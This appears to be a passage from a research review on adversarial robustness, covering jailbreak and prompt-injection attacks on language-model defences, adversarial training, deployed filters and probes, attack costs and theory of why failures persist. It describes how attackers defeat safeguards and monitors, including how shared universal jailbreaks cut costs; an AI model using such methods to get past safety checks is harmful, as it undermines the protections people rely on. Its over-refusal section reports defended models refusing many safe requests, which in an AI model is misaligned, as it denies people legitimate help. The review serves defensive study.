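*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is the broadest test of such defences and covers twelve of them. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests, which used fixed lists of known attacks or generic searches with little computation. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computation and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. For some attacks, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better prompts. For others, they kept the most successful prompts and had a language model vary them. More than 500 people also tried to break defences in an online competition.

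Three of the defences had retrained the model itself, and all three failed:

- Circuit breakers: the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.
- StruQ, which trains a model on prompts that mark instructions and data separately so that it ignores instructions in the data: the attacker had to make the model produce a fixed phrase, and succeeded in every case tested.
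- MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to prefer responses that do the user's task over responses that follow an injected instruction: its reported attack success rate was 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test for models that use tools such as email. The adaptive search raised the rate to 96%.

The other nine defences used special prompts, separate filters or hidden test signals, and did little better. Each had its own test set, so the percentages don't show which was strongest.

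People were the most effective attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The participants' figure pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. Still, a defence can survive a good automated attack and fail against people. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple algorithms find harmful changes far better than people do.

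Nasr and colleagues blame the failure of the trained defences on training against fixed collections of attacks. They point out that in image classification, training has produced meaningful robustness only when it repeatedly searches for attacks on the current model, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Cascade training and the early one-step methods support this view.

Data Sentinel, another of the twelve, suggests that searching for attacks during training isn't enough by itself. Its prompt-injection detector was trained with a min-max objective, but the attacker still made the protected model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attack redefined the task in innocent-looking terms, and the training search had apparently not prepared the detector for that.

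### Activation consistency training

Shah and colleagues' method seems to break the rule about fixed collections. It uses pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request x and a jailbreak x̃ that asks for the same thing. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(\tilde{x})[\ell,t]-h_0(x)[\ell,t]\big\|^2.$$

Here h[ℓ, t] is the model's activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h₀ is the activations of the original model, which stays fixed. The sum covers only the last few tokens that both prompts share, usually about six, which mark the start of the model's turn. So when the model starts to respond to the jailbreak, its internal state should match the one the plain request would have produced. Since the original model usually refuses plain requests, the trained model should refuse the jailbreak too.

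The training set had only about 100 such pairs per model, all prepared in advance, plus 100 harmless prompts. To test the defended models, Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch against each one. The attacker practised on 15 harmful requests and then had up to 40 attempts at each of 85 requests it had not seen. For prompt injection, a similar attacker had eight attempts per example. In the table, an attack on a request or example is successful if any attempt worked. For jailbreaks, the rates for undefended models also include the practice requests.

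| Model | Jailbreaks, undefended | Jailbreaks, defended | Injections, undefended | Injections, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 100% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 90.9% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 96.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 100% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 30% | 100% | 96.3% |

The jailbreak results are impressive for a defence trained on a fixed set, and they count as measured robustness because the attackers trained against the defended models. The method may work because it fixes the model's internal state at the point where the response begins, rather than teaching the model to recognise particular attacks. When the researchers replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance, it still refused at least 98% of the time.

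But this was a much weaker test than Nasr and colleagues'. Each attacker was a small language model with about 1,800 practice attempts, and the test included no human attackers or gradient-based attacks. An attacker that almost never succeeds also learns little from training and may stop improving, as some of the KataGo adversaries probably did. Even at face value, zero successes on 85 requests is compatible with a true success rate of about 4% on similar requests.

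The injection results show how misleading fixed tests can be. On the same benchmark, ready-made injections succeeded only 2.0% of the time against the defended Gemma model and 0.7% against Qwen3-8B. The trained attacker succeeded on 96.3% of the examples against Gemma, though a second table in the paper lists 100%. The attacker had eight attempts at each example, but this explains little of the difference, because eight attempts that each work 2% of the time can succeed on at most 16% of the examples.

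### Searching for attacks during training

Akhondzadeh and colleagues did run the search during training. In each round, they attacked the current model with several automated methods, making about 228,000 attempts on Llama-3-8B, and kept the prompts that worked. They used a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher received the plain request, in some cases with an added instruction to refuse, while the model in training received the attacked version and wrote a response. At every token of that response, training moved the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because many of these responses began by complying, the model could learn to stop complying partway through.

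They also prove a limit on how far the model can fall short of its teacher. Starting from the same partial response, let r be the probability that the model goes on to refuse and r₀ the teacher's probability of doing so. Then

$$|r-r_0|\le\sqrt{K/2},$$

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions over the rest of the response. If the teacher refuses 95% of the time and K is 0.02, the model refuses at least 85% of the time. If K is 2 or more, the formula gives no information. This is not a certificate for the finished model, because training only approximates K and samples a limited number of prompts and responses.

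The next table compares several ways of hardening Llama-3-8B. The test used 100 requests, and an attack counts as successful if any attack method tried on a request produced harmful help. The last column shows how many requests the model answered out of 250 that are safe but resemble harmful ones.

| Additional training | Attack success | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.0% |
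| Attack prompts (DAT) | 47% | 42.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 96% | 52.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 98% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

Self-distillation did by far the best against these attacks, but its training had included the same kinds of attack with different requests, so the 8% is weak evidence about how it would do against new kinds. The model also gave harmful help on five of the 100 requests without any jailbreak, when the researchers repeated the plain request many times. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so an attacker can sometimes succeed just by asking again.

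OpenAI has used a similar idea on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model together with a varied group of defending models, using about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. In each round:

1. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and one place to insert text, such as an email or a web page.
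2. It tests drafts on the defender and revises them.
3. It submits a final attack, and automated checks reject any that break the rules.
4. Training rewards the attacker if the attack works, and rewards the defender for resisting it and completing the user's task.

With a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow range of attacks. Using several defenders produced more varied attacks. Self-play in Go probably lacks this variety. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

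GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time in a prompt-injection exercise with scenarios kept out of training. On several other sets of attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. Some of the failures may be errors in the tests, and Wallace and colleagues deliberately chose hard attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people wrote for a 2025 competition, but they wrote those attacks against older models.

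The test was partly adaptive, since GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A stronger test would train it further against GPT-5.6. KataGo also held up well against existing adversaries before losing to newly trained ones. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

Smaller projects have also trained both the attacker and the defender. In *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), where attacks span several turns of conversation, the trained defender reduced attack success by 68.3% on one outside test set and 52.6% on another. But the attacker in that comparison was the original, untrained model, so the result doesn't show how the defender would handle the stronger attacker from the same project. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training the attacker by itself first, because a defender that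 wins too easily stops getting useful attacks to learn from.

### What an attack costs

A defence that attackers can break may still be useful if breaking it takes a lot of computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the arithmetic operations that jailbreaks require. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received additional safety training by reinforcement learning, and gave each attack up to ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests. The last two columns show how many trillion operations per request it took to reach a 50% success rate.

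| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | Cost, original | Cost, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another language model | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Gradient search (GCG) | 36% | 67% | never reached 50% | 189.0 |

Safety training helped noticeably against rewritten prompts, barely helped against templates, and made the model more vulnerable to gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the safety training used natural language, while gradient search produces token strings unlike anything in it. Attackers don't need gradient search anyway, since templates succeed more often and take much less compute. None of the three attacks adapted to the safety training, so attackers may need even less compute than these results suggest.

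Protection also varied with the subject of the request. In the safety-trained model, template attacks needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime. An average over all requests doesn't show that difference, and an attacker can choose the subject.

Later training can weaken refusals too. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests against the supervised version of another model, Tulu 3, and on 90% after two further stages of training.

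### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests. The last column of the Llama-3-8B table comes from XSTest, a set of safe requests chosen because they look harmful. Self-distillation and training on attack prompts each cut the share of these requests that the model answered from 80% to less than 45%. Circuit breakers left that share almost unchanged but also stopped very few attacks.

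Unnecessary refusals increased even more for Qwen2.5-14B, where self-distillation lowered the share from 84.0% to 31.2%. The model's refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on harmless XSTest requests containing a word that can also have a harmful meaning, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. XSTest probably exaggerates the effect on everyday use, since few ordinary requests look so suspicious. The effect matters more for people who work in medicine or security, whose legitimate questions often look suspicious.

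Standard tests of ability can miss this problem completely. The self-distilled Llama model scored 63.3% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, down from 63.8%. Shah and colleagues found that their jailbreak defence lowered MMLU scores by about 3 to 8 points. Those drops are large enough to matter, but they don't measure how many safe requests the defended models would refuse.

Including harmless requests in training reduces over-refusal. After one round of self-distillation, a Llama model trained with them answered 75.6% of the XSTest requests, while one trained without them answered none. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also trained a model with supervised refusals on a mix of attacked prompts and harmless requests. After three rounds, no attack succeeded on the harmful requests used in training, but the model answered only 3.6% of the safe requests.

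## How secure are the best deployed safeguards against misuse?

The best deployed safeguards stop most attackers, and even skilled ones may need dozens of hours to get past them. But experts with automated tools have broken them, and nobody has a proof that covers every prompt. Some other leading models have much weaker safeguards. In July 2026, researchers broke the safeguards on two of the four models they compared, at an estimated cost of less than $300 each.

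### Defences around the model

Refusal training changes only the model, and Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks usually defeat it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other defences:

- An input filter checks each prompt, and an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Both are usually language models themselves.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text.
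- The company can ban or restrict suspicious accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk.
- When someone discovers a jailbreak, the company can retrain the model or its filters on it. OpenAI also tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

An attacker has to get past all of these safeguards at once without losing their account. Most of these safeguards don't protect open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the filters. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

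### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the input and output filters that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The developers turned this list into training data in three steps:

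1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, along with answers to them.
2. The developers translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples to make them more varied.
3. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new ones.

The third step resembles adversarial training, but the attacks apparently came from descriptions of older attacks, not from a search for inputs on which the current filters failed.

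Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful requests in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

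The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues trained improved filters. They tested these only with automated attacks, which means the 3,000 hours of attacks are evidence only about the prototype. With the improved filters, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without them. The filters raised the share of refused requests in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

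### The second generation

Later testing showed that attackers could evade separate filters for the prompt and the answer by making each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

Running this classifier on all traffic took 50% more computation than the old filters. To reduce the cost, they put a linear probe in front of it. For each token t, the basic version of the probe calculates

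$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot x_t+b),$$

where x_t is the model's activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

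In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of their scores to decide whether to block the answer. The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a high-risk failure if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk failures | Computation, relative to the old filters | Real traffic refused |
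|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk failure took 30 hours to find, and no attack got all eight questions answered at that level of detail.

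The savings in computation are clear, but the evidence for better security is weaker. If the final system failed as often as the old filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The rules for paying testers also changed between systems, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Paid testers may also be less capable than the strongest attackers. They found no universal jailbreak against the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts, while lowering the strongest model's test performance by only about 2%.

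False refusals also remain a problem. The final system refused about one request in 2,000, but a company can change that rate by making its filters more or less cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes a temporarily wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false alarms. An index announced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

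### Google's probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. One reason is that many probes average their scores over all the tokens in a prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 1 and the other 9,900 score 0, the average is 0.01. The researchers' new design uses the highest score instead, which stays at 1 however long the prompt is.

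They also combined the probe with a language model. The system allows prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and uses the language model to classify the rest. On its own, the best probe was about as accurate as a filter using Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

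These results show that companies can afford to monitor all their traffic, but not that monitoring stops determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced attacker put together another 500. The attacks went through each company's ordinary paid API and didn't adapt to the model's responses.

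The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as breaking a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject, and continued only if it worked on at least half of them.

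| Model | Random attacks that broke it (of 1,000) | Expert attacks that broke it (of 500) | Cost per break, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Each of the two lower prices is the total spent attacking a model divided by the number of breaks. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a single break, accounting for the many successful attacks that are near-copies of each other. This estimate was higher, at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject. Gemini's cost is therefore under $300 only by the first method, but the models rank the same under both. Random search found no break for biological weapons on either model.

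The figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a break. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, and the researchers calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The limit applies only to random combinations of their techniques, and a better method might find a break for much less.

The test probably makes the strongest models look safer than they are, because it left out adaptive attacks, which tend to work best against strong defences. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, had already reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June, though a single jailbreak isn't necessarily universal. The automated judges also missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. But nobody checked whether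 the harmful answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks might not have helped a real attacker.

An earlier round, in late June, found no breaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Newer versions aren't always more secure. Expert attacks broke Grok 4.3 on biological weapons but did not break Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. FAR.AI does not appear to have published a later round by November 2026.

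### Break rates per attempt

More recent models appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. These were the rates in early December 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A break here means one successful attempt, not a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros for earlier OpenAI models. But low rates can add up. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at 1.4% would be

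$$1-(1-0.014)^{50}\approx 0.51.$$

At 5.7%, it would be about 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent. If 1.4% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, repeating one randomly chosen attack 50 times would still have only a 1.4% chance of success. But once an attacker found an attack that worked, it would work every time. Attackers also learn from failures, which can raise their chances.

Gray Swan's November 2026 contest suggests that skill and reusing attacks matter a lot. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them produced a break. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, averaging about 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have made few attempts.

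Bans matter because they limit the number of attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would have about a 12% chance of succeeding before the ban, even if nothing else limited the number of attempts. With ten accounts, the chance would rise to about 73%. Bans therefore help much more if the company makes it hard to open new accounts.

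### Is the cost of an attack the right measure?

The effort needed to break a safeguard is a useful measure because most attackers have limited time, money and skill. A defence that turns ten minutes of work into several hours will make some of them give up and give the company more chances to notice the rest. Davies reports that testers broke every system they examined, but the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, after a decade of research on adversarial robustness, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse.

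This protection can disappear if someone shares a universal jailbreak. The discoverer pays for the search once, and everyone else only has to copy the result. If the search costs D, n attackers share the result, and each use costs r, the cost per attacker is

$$\frac{D}{n}+r.$$

A search that costs $14,200 costs $142 per person if 100 people share the result. Sharing it also removes the need for skill, which may have been the larger obstacle.

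A shared jailbreak does more damage the longer the company takes to find and block it. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because companies often patch the exact versions that circulate widely. A jailbreak shared within a small group might last much longer. Some companies fail to patch even public ones. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested.

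A safeguard's security therefore depends not only on the price of finding a jailbreak, but also on how many harmful tasks the jailbreak works on, whether others can easily use it, and how long it lasts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity rating that covers some of these factors. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating considers how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how broadly it works, and how easy it is to deploy.

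Attackers can also switch to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that overall security depends greatly on the least secure leading model an attacker can access. Someone who can get enough help from Grok 4.5 for $58 has no reason to spend $14,000 getting it from Claude Fable 5. Strong safeguards on one model therefore matter most for harmful tasks that less capable or less protected models can't do.

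## Why do failures return after adversarial training?

Failures return mostly because the search used in training misses some of them, or because a model that resists attacks on its training data still fails on new inputs. Researchers have also proposed deeper causes, such as a conflict between robustness and accuracy, but none applies in every field.

| Field | Allowed inputs precisely stated? | Worst input found or bounded? | Failures labelled automatically? | Grade of success |
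|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Yes, by a pixel limit | Only for small networks or small changes | Mostly, since the image usually keeps its label | Measured robustness, with proofs around some images |
| Malware detectors | For some kinds of change | For some simple changes | Yes, if the altered program still works | Mostly resistance to attacks already seen |
| Spam filters | Only in simplified models | For linear filters and deleted words | Partly, through users' reports | Mostly resistance to attacks already seen |
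| Go programs | Yes, by the rules | No | Yes, by the result of the game | Resistance to attacks already seen |
| Two-player limit poker | Yes, by the rules | Yes, exactly | Yes, by the winnings | Proof |
| Small controllers | Yes, by a region and equations of motion | Yes, by a verifier | Yes, by a formula | Proof, if the equations are right |
| Language models trained to refuse | No | No | Only by a judge that makes mistakes | Mostly resistance to attacks already seen |
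| Deployed safeguards | No | No | Only by a judge that makes mistakes | Measured robustness for the best |

Only poker and small controllers have a "yes" in all three middle columns, and only they ended in a proof covering the whole problem. Go differs from poker in just one of those columns. Its rules define every legal move, and the result of the game shows who failed, but nobody can calculate the best reply to KataGo. This difference suggests that being able to bound the worst case matters most. The evidence is limited, though, because there are only two successes, both on problems small enough to check exactly.

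### Incomplete search

Adversarial training can only remove failures that its search finds. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) says many researchers consider the method unreliable for this reason: it protects against the attacks that developers anticipated, but an attacker can use a new one.

This explanation fits most of the cases in the table. Verifiers found unsafe states in several control tasks after the attack search had stopped finding any. New adversaries beat KataGo with rings of stones it had not trained on, and malware evaded hardened Android detectors by using unfamiliar code fragments. A search can also miss failures because it maximises the wrong quantity, as Robey and colleagues showed for the usual loss.

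It doesn't explain why image classifiers fail within the pixel limit. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD until it classified nearly all the training images correctly, even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%. Training had removed nearly all the failures that PGD found around the training images, but the same kind of search easily found new ones around images the network had never seen.

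### The need for more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require much more data than ordinary accuracy. In their model, each input is a list of d numbers. The two classes form overlapping clouds of points, centred on opposite sides of zero. The clouds are far enough apart that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. An attacker may then change each number by up to ε. If n is the number of examples needed for a classifier with at most 1% error under attack, then for a fixed, small ε,

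$$\frac{c}{\log d}\ \le\ \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\ \le\ c',$$

where c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, the expected error under attack is almost one half, about as bad as always giving the same answer. This holds for every learning algorithm, so a better training method can't avoid it.

Robustness requires the extra examples because a classifier learned from one example has weights that are partly noise. On an ordinary input, that noise mostly cancels out, but an attacker can make it add up. More examples average the noise away. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, and for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388. These figures show how the requirement grows with d, but they don't estimate how many photographs a real network needs.

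The requirement disappears in a similar model where every number is either −1 or 1. A classifier can round each altered number back to the nearer of the two values. This erases small attacks, so one example is enough again. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness was much easier to achieve for digits than for photographs.

Recent theory suggests that the training rule is also a cause. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, up to a constant factor, a guarantee that holds for every data distribution takes no more examples with robustness than without it. This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, who compared robust and ordinary learning on a distribution where ordinary learning is unusually easy. For linear classifiers, a guarantee on every distribution already takes a number of examples proportional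 to d, which is more than √d, even without robustness.

But standard adversarial training may not achieve that guarantee. It selects one model that withstands attacks on the training data. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) explains that for some simple families of models, this approach can fail however much data there is. Both 2026 papers solve the problem by training many models on random parts of the data and taking a majority vote. If an attacker can fool each of nine models but needs a different change to the input for each one, any single change fools only one model, and the other eight outvote it.

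The proofs assume a perfect search for attacks, and Montasser shows that some families need an enormous number of models. Real networks also tend to fail on the same inputs, so a vote among them would be less effective.

Data requirements may also explain why the last failures persist. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), protecting against nearly all changes can take no more data than ordinary learning, while protecting against every change can take arbitrarily more.

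The data explanation fits photographs fairly well. Adding synthetic images raised robust accuracy, although Bartoldson and colleagues predict that this accuracy will level off near 90%. Networks also seem to memorise difficult training images instead of learning from them. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that memorisation gets worse and accuracy on new images falls further when attackers are allowed to make larger changes to an image.

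A shortage of training data is a weaker explanation for failures in the other fields. KataGo learned from tens of millions of games, so the problem was probably too little variety among them. Malware detectors and spam filters needed examples of new tricks, and more examples of old tricks would not have been a substitute.

### Predictive patterns that people don't use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many attacks exploit real patterns in the data. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, including faint patterns that people never notice. If a small change to the input can reverse such a pattern, an attacker can use that change to alter the network's answer.

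They tested this with a training set that looked entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person, it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

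The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% when they always replaced each class with the same wrong one. In that version, everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns.

The researchers also built a training set that mainly kept the patterns an adversarially trained network used. A network trained on this set with ordinary training was considerably robust, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data. Different networks can learn the same patterns from the data, which helps explain why attacks designed for one network often fool another.

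Other causes probably contribute. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks don't use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap and interfere with each other. In small test networks, adversarial training reduced this overlap, but the resulting networks were often more robust than their remaining overlap would predict, so overlap isn't a complete explanation.

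The idea of predictive but fragile patterns also fits spam and malware, where attackers add innocent words or harmless code.

The hidden-pattern explanation fits Go less naturally, because amateurs already know a rule that covers both ordinary groups and rings. For language models, hidden patterns might explain attacks that use strange strings of tokens, but many jailbreaks rely on persuasive text that anyone can read.

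### Conflict between robustness and accuracy

If the most accurate classifier has to rely on fragile patterns, a robust one must give up some accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this happens even in a very simple example.

Suppose the correct label is either +1 or −1, and the input has 10,001 numbers. The first number equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is shifted 0.03 towards the label. Each of these is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

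An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, but hardly affects the first number. A classifier that uses only the first number is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack, while one that uses the average is over 99% accurate normally and less than 1% accurate under attack.

No classifier can do very well on both measures. If p is the reliability of the first number and a classifier has an ordinary error rate of at most δ, then

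$$\text{accuracy under attack}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. An attacked input whose first number is right looks just like an ordinary input of the opposite class whose first number is wrong, so a classifier can label the attacked input correctly only if it mislabels the ordinary one. Ordinary inputs whose first number is wrong make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a total error rate of 1% mislabels at most a fifth of them. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the 95% of attacked inputs whose first number is right, which is 19% of the total.

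Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image collections don't have this problem. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. They proved that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and resists any change smaller than half the gap.

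The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to learn it. Constructing the classifier would require knowing every image that belongs to each class, including those outside the training set. The proof also assumes that altered images keep their labels, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that they don't always, even when the alterations are within the usual limit.

Greater robustness has come with lower accuracy in several fields. Robust image classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered images, monotonic malware detectors are usually less accurate, and hardened language models often refuse harmless requests. But Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no built-in conflict between robustness and ordinary performance, and the programs they defended still lost to new attacks.

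The example of Tsipras and colleagues also doesn't explain why failures return. In that example, adversarial training reaches 95% accuracy and keeps it against every attack within the limit. A conflict between robustness and accuracy can explain why robust models are less accurate, but not why attackers still succeed after the defender has accepted lower accuracy.

### Robust models that are hard to learn

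A robust model may exist, and the data may be enough to identify it, but finding it could take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a classification task with this property. An ordinary classifier is easy to learn, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust one. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs an exponential number of queries to find the robust one. These algorithms include gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

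*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result from a standard cryptographic assumption, without restricting learners to averages. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes tasks where robust classifiers exist, but even running one takes too much computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

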